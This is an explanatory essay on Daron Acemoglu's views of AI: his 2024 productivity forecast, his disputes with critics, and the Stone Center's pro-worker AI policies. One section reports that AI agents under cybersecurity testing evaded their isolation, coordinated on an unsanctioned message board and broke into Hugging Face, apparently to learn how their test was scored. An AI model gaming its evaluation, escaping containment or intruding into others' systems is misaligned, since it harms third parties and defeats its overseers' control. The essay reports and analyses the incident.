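Acemoglu put a number on his doubts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He forecast what AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labor and capital together. The core of the method is one multiplication:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect work worth 20% of GDP and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that. The resulting share is 4.6%, which press reports give as "about 5% of tasks." He estimated that AI would cut labor costs in these tasks by 27%. Labor makes up 53.5% of their cost, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

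The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8%. The table uses the inputs in the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which the center updated in November 2026. The last column shows what Acemoglu's forecast would become if he adopted only that one input from Aghion and Bunel.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's forecast with this input changed |
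|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of the tasks' cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

In proportional terms, about four-fifths of the tenfold gap comes from the top two rows combined, which cover how much work AI can do and how much of that work firms will hand over. The disagreement over how much money AI saves on each task accounts for much less.

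Acemoglu's headline forecast is lower than 0.66% because he thinks the early experiments tested easy tasks, with clear instructions and a clear right answer, and that AI will save less on harder ones. Smith quotes the adjusted forecast as less than 0.53%. In a Fortune interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives it as roughly 0.55%, with a rise in GDP of 1% or 1.5%.

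A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, which Anthropic hosts on its website, uses a similar formula for the six years to 2030. It estimates a gain of 0.7% in its modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one. The modest scenario assumes a cost saving close to Acemoglu's and a similar share of tasks, but the gain takes six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for 60% of that work, and the cost of the work done with AI falls by more than half.

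These calculations count only savings on work that people already do and leave out new products and new tasks, which Acemoglu calls "the real pathway to true human complementarity". The forecast is therefore poor evidence of how much AI could achieve if developers built the tools he wants. It also assumes that AI stays well short of AGI, and he told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require something close to AGI.

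Acemoglu told Cowen in July 2026 that he would now revise his forecast "up a little bit, but not radically". He said models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary businesses need had developed slowly. It would be a "game-changer", he said, if AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, produced off-the-shelf software for small firms within two or three years. Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, about seven times Acemoglu's 2024 forecast. Acemoglu said that would be amazing and that he wished it were so. He expects one or two very fast years in an otherwise ordinary decade.

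Smith finds the forecast hard to reconcile with a 2026 paper that Acemoglu wrote with Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott. They found that places with lower birth rates had faster growth in wages and in output per working-age adult, and argued that a shortage of young workers had encouraged labor-saving technology. Smith says Acemoglu can't tell people to rely on automation to make up for an aging population while also warning that it lowers wages and adds little to productivity. Acemoglu answers in the Cowen interview that automation does more good when workers are scarce. That resolves much of the contradiction over wages, since a robot that fills a vacant job displaces nobody. But it doesn't explain why AI should add so little to productivity if earlier labor-saving technology raised it substantially.

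### Capability and output in late 2026

In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues called AGI "distant" but said they couldn't rule it out. They also wrote that AI was "not ready to automate most expert work". At a conference in Toronto in April, Acemoglu rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

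The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests this directly. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

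Even the best system fails on most of these projects, so the claim about "most expert work" narrowly holds on this measure. But a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months makes it look risky to call AGI "distant". It also weakens the argument that automation needs near-perfect reliability, because a client who can easily check a finished design can let the machine try first and pay a person only when it fails. The index covers work that people can deliver as computer files, though, and many of the workers Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind, such as electricians and nurses, do much of their work in person.

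The evidence on output is more favorable to Acemoglu. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, slides for a World Bank talk in May, Acemoglu (2026) lists experiments with impressive gains, including one in which programmers using an AI assistant worked up to 56% faster, but calls the overall results mixed. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, shows how gains can shrink before they reach customers. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

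This can happen even if the coding tools work perfectly. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and planning, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job gets only about 30% faster. Planning, testing and approval limit the gain until AI or a reorganized company speeds them up too.

The freelance scores suggest that Acemoglu's forecast set the share of work AI can affect too low. The software study supports his view that useful applications lag behind the models and that savings on one task don't lead to a proportional gain in output. Neither result shows what happened to wages, or whether developers could have built something better for workers.

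### The dispute with The Economist

On August 17, 2026, The Economist published a long attack on Acemoglu's career under a headline that called the world's most influential economist "oddly unconvincing". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, the writers revisited old disputes about his work on colonial institutions and, on AI, focused on the 2024 forecast. They cited criticism of it from Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, and reported Acemoglu's admission that he had missed "agentic AI".

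On X, Acemoglu called the article a "hit piece", and The Economist then published his letter. Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports that he described the article as hostile, weak and written in bad faith. The writers had quoted unnamed economists and said these economists would admit their doubts about him after a few drinks. Acemoglu asked whether the magazine would print a letter from him saying that most people, after a few drinks, told him The Economist was no longer worth subscribing to.

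Some of Acemoglu's defenders thought the argument was really about politics. A commentary in the Dhaka Courier noted that The Economist's article did not explain why the academic disputes mattered until it reached his worries about AI, jobs and democracy. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) took his side against the magazine but called his own proposals "all too vague". Smith, whom The Economist quoted by name, thought most of its criticisms were justified but denied that they discredited Acemoglu as a researcher.

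The anonymous remarks are very weak evidence. Overlooking agents is a real error, because systems that can finish a whole project can take on work the forecast left out. But the forecast runs to 2034, and a wrong assumption about the technology in 2024 doesn't yet show how large the productivity gain will be.

### "Distorted intelligence"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate that September that such behavior was a sign of "distorted intelligence" and not of approaching superintelligence. Developers train models to score well on measures that can't fully capture what people want, so the models find unauthorized ways to score well. Acemoglu suspects that the result is "a brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more often as people demand more from it. He added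 in October that acting independently toward a goal doesn't prove intelligence, since plants and insects do it too.

The economist Joshua Gans replied to this and six other questions that Acemoglu posted on X, and collected both sides in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He agrees that people choose what an AI system aims at, and that the choices of a few people in the labs therefore affect everyone else. But he denies that superintelligence and distortion are alternatives. A system can be "super AND distorted", he writes, and AI safety researchers have long worried about that combination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine so good at pursuing its goal of making paperclips that it causes a disaster.

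The Hugging Face attack fits Gans's description better. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. That is the distortion Acemoglu describes, but breaking into another organization's systems also took considerable skill.

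The two economists also disagree about what to do. Acemoglu would keep AI within safe domains and handle it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that this would stop most experimentation and leave the rest to a few organizations, and he notes that his own AI start-up would probably not have been allowed. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as people do with each other's faults. That works best when the harm is small and reversible. Acemoglu's plan also has a weakness, because the July agents were already supposed to be isolated. Isolation might contain a system that is merely brittle, but it is much harder to contain one that is also good at escaping.

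## From the book to a research and policy program

Four months after *Power and Progress* came out, Acemoglu and Johnson worked with David Autor to turn its argument into proposals for the federal government. *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2023), published that September, proposed five policies to encourage AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. It was the first policy memo from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which began inside MIT's Blueprint Labs with a gift from the Hewlett Foundation and formally launched on January 22, 2024. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Autor said that most economists saw the decline of good jobs as inevitable and thought policy could do little more than educate workers to fit the market or compensate those who lost out. The initiative set out to challenge that view. It focuses on Americans without a four-year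 college degree, who make up about 65% of the workforce.

In May, MIT (2025) announced a gift from the James M. and Cathleen D. Stone Foundation that enlarged the initiative and added wealth inequality to its subjects. On July 1, 2025, the initiative became part of the new Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, which joined 11 other centers the foundation funds. Acemoglu leads the center, with Autor and Johnson as co-directors. The center publishes research and policy papers, holds events, supports affiliated researchers and trains younger scholars.

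At the public launch on November 3, 2025, Acemoglu wore a baseball cap that read "pro-worker AI". According to MIT News' *Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work Launches* (2025), he said such AI might need public investment in systems built on reliable knowledge of particular fields. The three directors are also helping to develop a tool that would analyze pupils' short quizzes, then suggest how a teacher could group the pupils and what to teach each group. They plan to test it first in a large Indian state.

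### Five kinds of technology

In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They use "expertise" to mean the know-how for a particular task, which earns high pay only if employers need it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards learn the job in one to three days and earn about $40,000 a year, while controllers train for years and earn about $145,000.

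The paper sorts technologies into five kinds, and all but one of its examples come from electricians' work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Unclear |
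| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oxygen monitor | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Unclear |
| New task-creating | Computer networks and fiber optics | Up | Up | Yes |

A better tool doesn't automatically count as good for workers. Suppose an electrician wires 10 rooms a day at $50 a room. An electric cable stripper lets her wire 12, but her competitors have one too, and the price falls to $40. She now takes in $480 a day instead of $500. If the price had fallen only to $45, she would take in $540. Improving the machine instead of the worker's speed has the same uncertain effect. Neither change moves tasks between people and machines, so the labor share hardly changes.

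A cable-laying robot takes over a task from workers, which lowers labor's share of income in that industry and makes knowledge of cabling less valuable. But how much automation hurts workers depends on which task it takes. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI, including in their 2023 strike, because it threatened the storytelling they are paid for. In the July 2026 Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen cited a new study of France that found automation had not reduced the labor share. Acemoglu answered that automation clearly lowers the labor share within firms and industries, but that its effect on whole economies is more complicated.

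New tasks, by contrast, raise the labor share. Fiber optic cable, for example, created a need for experts in fiber optic cabling. But new work makes expertise more valuable only if the work is hard to learn. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues regard these as closer to "more work" than to "new work", because almost anyone could do them and the pay was low.

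Expertise-leveling technology lets one group do work that used to require another group's training. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen, which once took a phlebotomist, a lab technician and a doctor or nurse. The medical technician's skills become more valuable, while the other workers' skills become somewhat less scarce unless they can move on to harder cases.

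### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the test to three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, a job held by 161,000 Americans at a median salary of $79,000.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair. The worker does the looking and the manual work, while the software determines what to do. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for a mechanic's training, so mechanics' pay would fall even if cheaper maintenance led airlines to hire more people.

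The AMT Assistant (AMT is the industry's abbreviation for these technicians) works with a trained mechanic. She uploads photographs, test data and notes, and it suggests further tests, fills in the paperwork and lets her practice on realistic cases. She can diagnose rare faults she couldn't have handled before, which counts as a new task. But a junior mechanic can also do much of what only veterans used to do, so the tool is partly expertise-leveling and veterans may face more competition.

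AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does that work yet, so the retrained mechanics don't take work from others. It is the only one of the three that passes the test outright.

It passes because of the state of the job market, though, not anything in the software. The authors acknowledge that in a few years the first spacecraft mechanics may resent a Liftoff II that trains their competitors even faster. The same kind of program would then be expertise-leveling. They also grant that the Automator would open the trade to people who would otherwise have taken worse-paid work.

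### Deaf couriers in China

Real tools are harder to classify, mostly because data is lacking. Schneider Electric's AI assistant reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports, but nobody has measured how it affected their pay.

Researchers do have pay data for a speech tool used by food couriers in China. Couriers often have to phone a customer to get into a locked apartment complex, which deaf couriers couldn't do. One of the country's two main delivery platforms introduced a system that lets the courier choose or type a message, which a natural-sounding AI voice delivers by phone. In *Empowering Inclusive Work*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) compared deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers with other couriers before and after the change.

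Two of the researchers said in a Hoover Institution interview, *AI For Hearing-Impaired Workers* (2026), that deaf couriers had earned 10% less per hour and received over 30% more bad ratings, which carry fines. The tool closed about a third of the pay gap and two-thirds of the ratings gap, and it helped couriers with the most severe hearing loss most. The February paper, which relied on an earlier draft, said the ratings gap had closed completely. AEI's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities* describes what appears to be the same study but reports that the pay gap fell from 8% to 3%. All three sources report that the tool helped, but the size of the effect is less certain.

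This is good evidence that AI can raise the pay of a disadvantaged group. It is weaker evidence for the five-part test, because the tool let deaf couriers phone customers, which other couriers already did. That looks more like expertise-leveling than creating a new task. A comparison between the two groups also can't show whether deaf couriers took some orders from the others.

The case also complicates the claim that markets neglect such tools. The platform introduced this one because it was profitable, and its rival soon copied it. Hoffman said the best policy in this setting might be for government to do relatively little, though he saw a stronger case for intervention for rare disabilities, where a tool would have few users.

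### From five proposals to nine

The 2026 paper keeps most of the 2023 memo's proposals and adds several. The last column of the table links each proposal to a step in the book's argument.

| Policy direction in 2026 | In the 2023 memo? | Step in the book's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education | Yes, as advice on which tools to adopt | Redirect technology |
| Build AI expertise in government | Yes | Strengthen countervailing power |
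| Fund research on AI that works with people | Yes | Redirect technology |
| Hold prize competitions for developers | Only as part of research funding | Redirect technology |
| Tax labor and equipment more evenly | Yes | Redirect technology |
| Enforce competition law against dominant AI firms | No | Strengthen countervailing power |
| Give workers a voice and limit surveillance | Yes | Strengthen countervailing power |
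| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid use in AI training | No | Help workers claim a share |
| Loosen occupational licensing | No | Let workers use new abilities |

The program's view of expertise-leveling also changed. In the 2023 memo, Acemoglu and colleagues hoped to raise pay by "leveling workers up", and they cited a study in which customer service agents with an AI tool became as proficient in three months as they used to in ten. By 2026 they thought leveling had both benefits and drawbacks. Yet loosening licensing rules so that nurse practitioners with AI tools can do more of what doctors do promotes leveling.

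The 2026 paper puts health care and education first because government already pays for so much of both. Public insurance covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money accounts for 92% of school spending. The paper cites a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records. Adoption rose from about 10% to nearly all hospitals in less than a decade. This shows that government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can pick one that makes nurses' or doctors' expertise more valuable.

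Governments have done some of what the program recommends, though not necessarily because of it. By June 2024, almost 80% of US patent examiners had used AI search tools that their office began introducing in 2021, and Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call these tools pro-worker. Federal agencies appointed chief AI officers after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and the Trump administration revoked the order but kept the posts. Each officer serves a single agency, whereas the 2023 memo called for a unit to advise all agencies. Since February 2025 the European Union has largely banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, which is one kind of limit on surveillance. US tax policy has moved in the opposite direction from the program's recommendations.

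### Taxing people more than machines

The tax proposal rests on *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which estimated the effective tax rates on labor and capital after deductions and allowances. The estimated rate on labor is 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. About half of that decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

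Suppose a worker would do a job for $70 after tax. At a 30% tax rate, the employer has to pay $100. A machine does the same job for $95, of which only $1 is tax. The firm saves $5 by buying the machine, but the economy spends $94 on work that someone would have done for $70.

The three economists calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Moving from the 2010s system to those rates would raise employment by 4% and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. They also considered leaving other taxes unchanged and adding a tax of about 10% on automation alone, which would raise employment by 1.1%. Such a tax would stop only so-so automation. But Acemoglu and Johnson concede in the book that automation taxes are impractical for now because someone would have to decide which machines count as automation. A general increase in the tax on equipment and software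 avoids that problem but would also make the AMT Assistant more expensive.

Critics dispute the premise. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, said a related MIT brief had the relative tax rates wrong and that taxing machinery more would significantly slow wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* adds that a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other productive work. The tax study itself cites a finding that counties that benefited more from faster write-offs had 2% higher employment than those that benefited less, which weakens the claim that the allowances destroy jobs. But wages there did not change, so the finding does not support ITIF's warning either.

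Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a summary of the study, singles out cutting "bonus depreciation" as a fix. Under the 2017 law, this allowance let companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment, and it began to phase out in 2023. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored the full deduction in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also let companies again immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States.

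### Can more people have a skill that stays scarce?

In a reply to the February paper, Gans finds a paradox in its definition of pro-worker technology. Such a technology has to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes it less scarce. Gans points out that education does the same. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. He doesn't recall anyone saying that schooling was therefore bad for workers, and he doubts that the three authors think so.

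The paradox disappears if demand grows faster than supply. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000, because digital data had created so much work for them. This is the new-task case, which is why the authors rely on it so heavily.

Gans's objection is stronger against their treatment of expertise-leveling. Mass education wouldn't exactly fail their test, since they class leveling as ambiguous and say that technologies outside the definition can still be good for society. They also accept that leveling often helps lower-paid workers most. Their example is ride-hailing, which reduced taxi drivers' earnings but opened the work to newcomers who now vastly outnumber the old drivers. Still, if universal literacy can't count as pro-worker under their test, they are using the word in an unusual sense. The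 test is whether any workers lose, but most people would want to know whether workers gain overall. Acemoglu was less strict when he told Cowen that pro-worker AI helps people do "new or more sophisticated things" and gave the example of nurses doing much more than before.

Gans also calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to a market failure. That is too harsh on the tax proposal, which addresses a specific distortion, and on the AI training proposal, which addresses companies' use of people's work without paying for it. The criticism is fairer when applied to the prize competitions and the call for more AI expertise in government, which would be useful whether or not the market favors automation.

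### Predicting what a tool will do

The book suggests subsidizing technologies that raise the labor share, but in his Noahpinion review, Smith asks how anyone could know which ones will before they exist. Some of the world's top experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, yet demand for radiologists boomed. He writes that a panel of officials who tried to judge inventions in advance would be "throwing darts at a dartboard" and would delay American companies while their Chinese rivals went ahead.

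An example in the February paper supports his case. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for custodial workers, gives them instructions and checks their work through a camera. Amazon's Flex app manages delivery drivers and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use much the same technology and say they differ in intention. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. If employers do, even a perfect forecast of the technology wouldn't show how it will affect workers.

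When Cowen raised the same problem on Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu answered that he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker and allow only that. He wants to "cultivate" pro-worker AI, starting with the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. Most of the nine proposals fit that approach. Taxing labor and equipment evenly requires no forecast about any particular tool. Officials in health care and education already have to choose what to buy, and they can try a tool in some schools or clinics before paying for it everywhere. The objection applies mainly to research grants and the subsidies proposed in the book, where the money comes before the results.

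Smith would rather raise workers' share after the fact. He suggests wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income, bargaining over pay for whole industries, and co-determination, which gives workers a say in how companies are run. A wage subsidy also influences technology, because it gives companies an extra reason to adopt tools they expect to make their workers more valuable, without an official having to identify those tools. The tax study recommends something similar. Both proposals would make labor cheaper to employ, tax capital more, and leave the choice of technology to firms. Bargaining rules and co-determination would give workers some of the countervailing power that the book calls for.

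The remaining disagreement is about whether better incentives are enough. Acemoglu thinks developers' ambitions, above all AGI, have to change first. Yet in the February paper he, Autor and Johnson write that, as economists, they have "little to say about how to change the ideology of a scientific field", and none of the nine policies deals directly with developers' ambitions.
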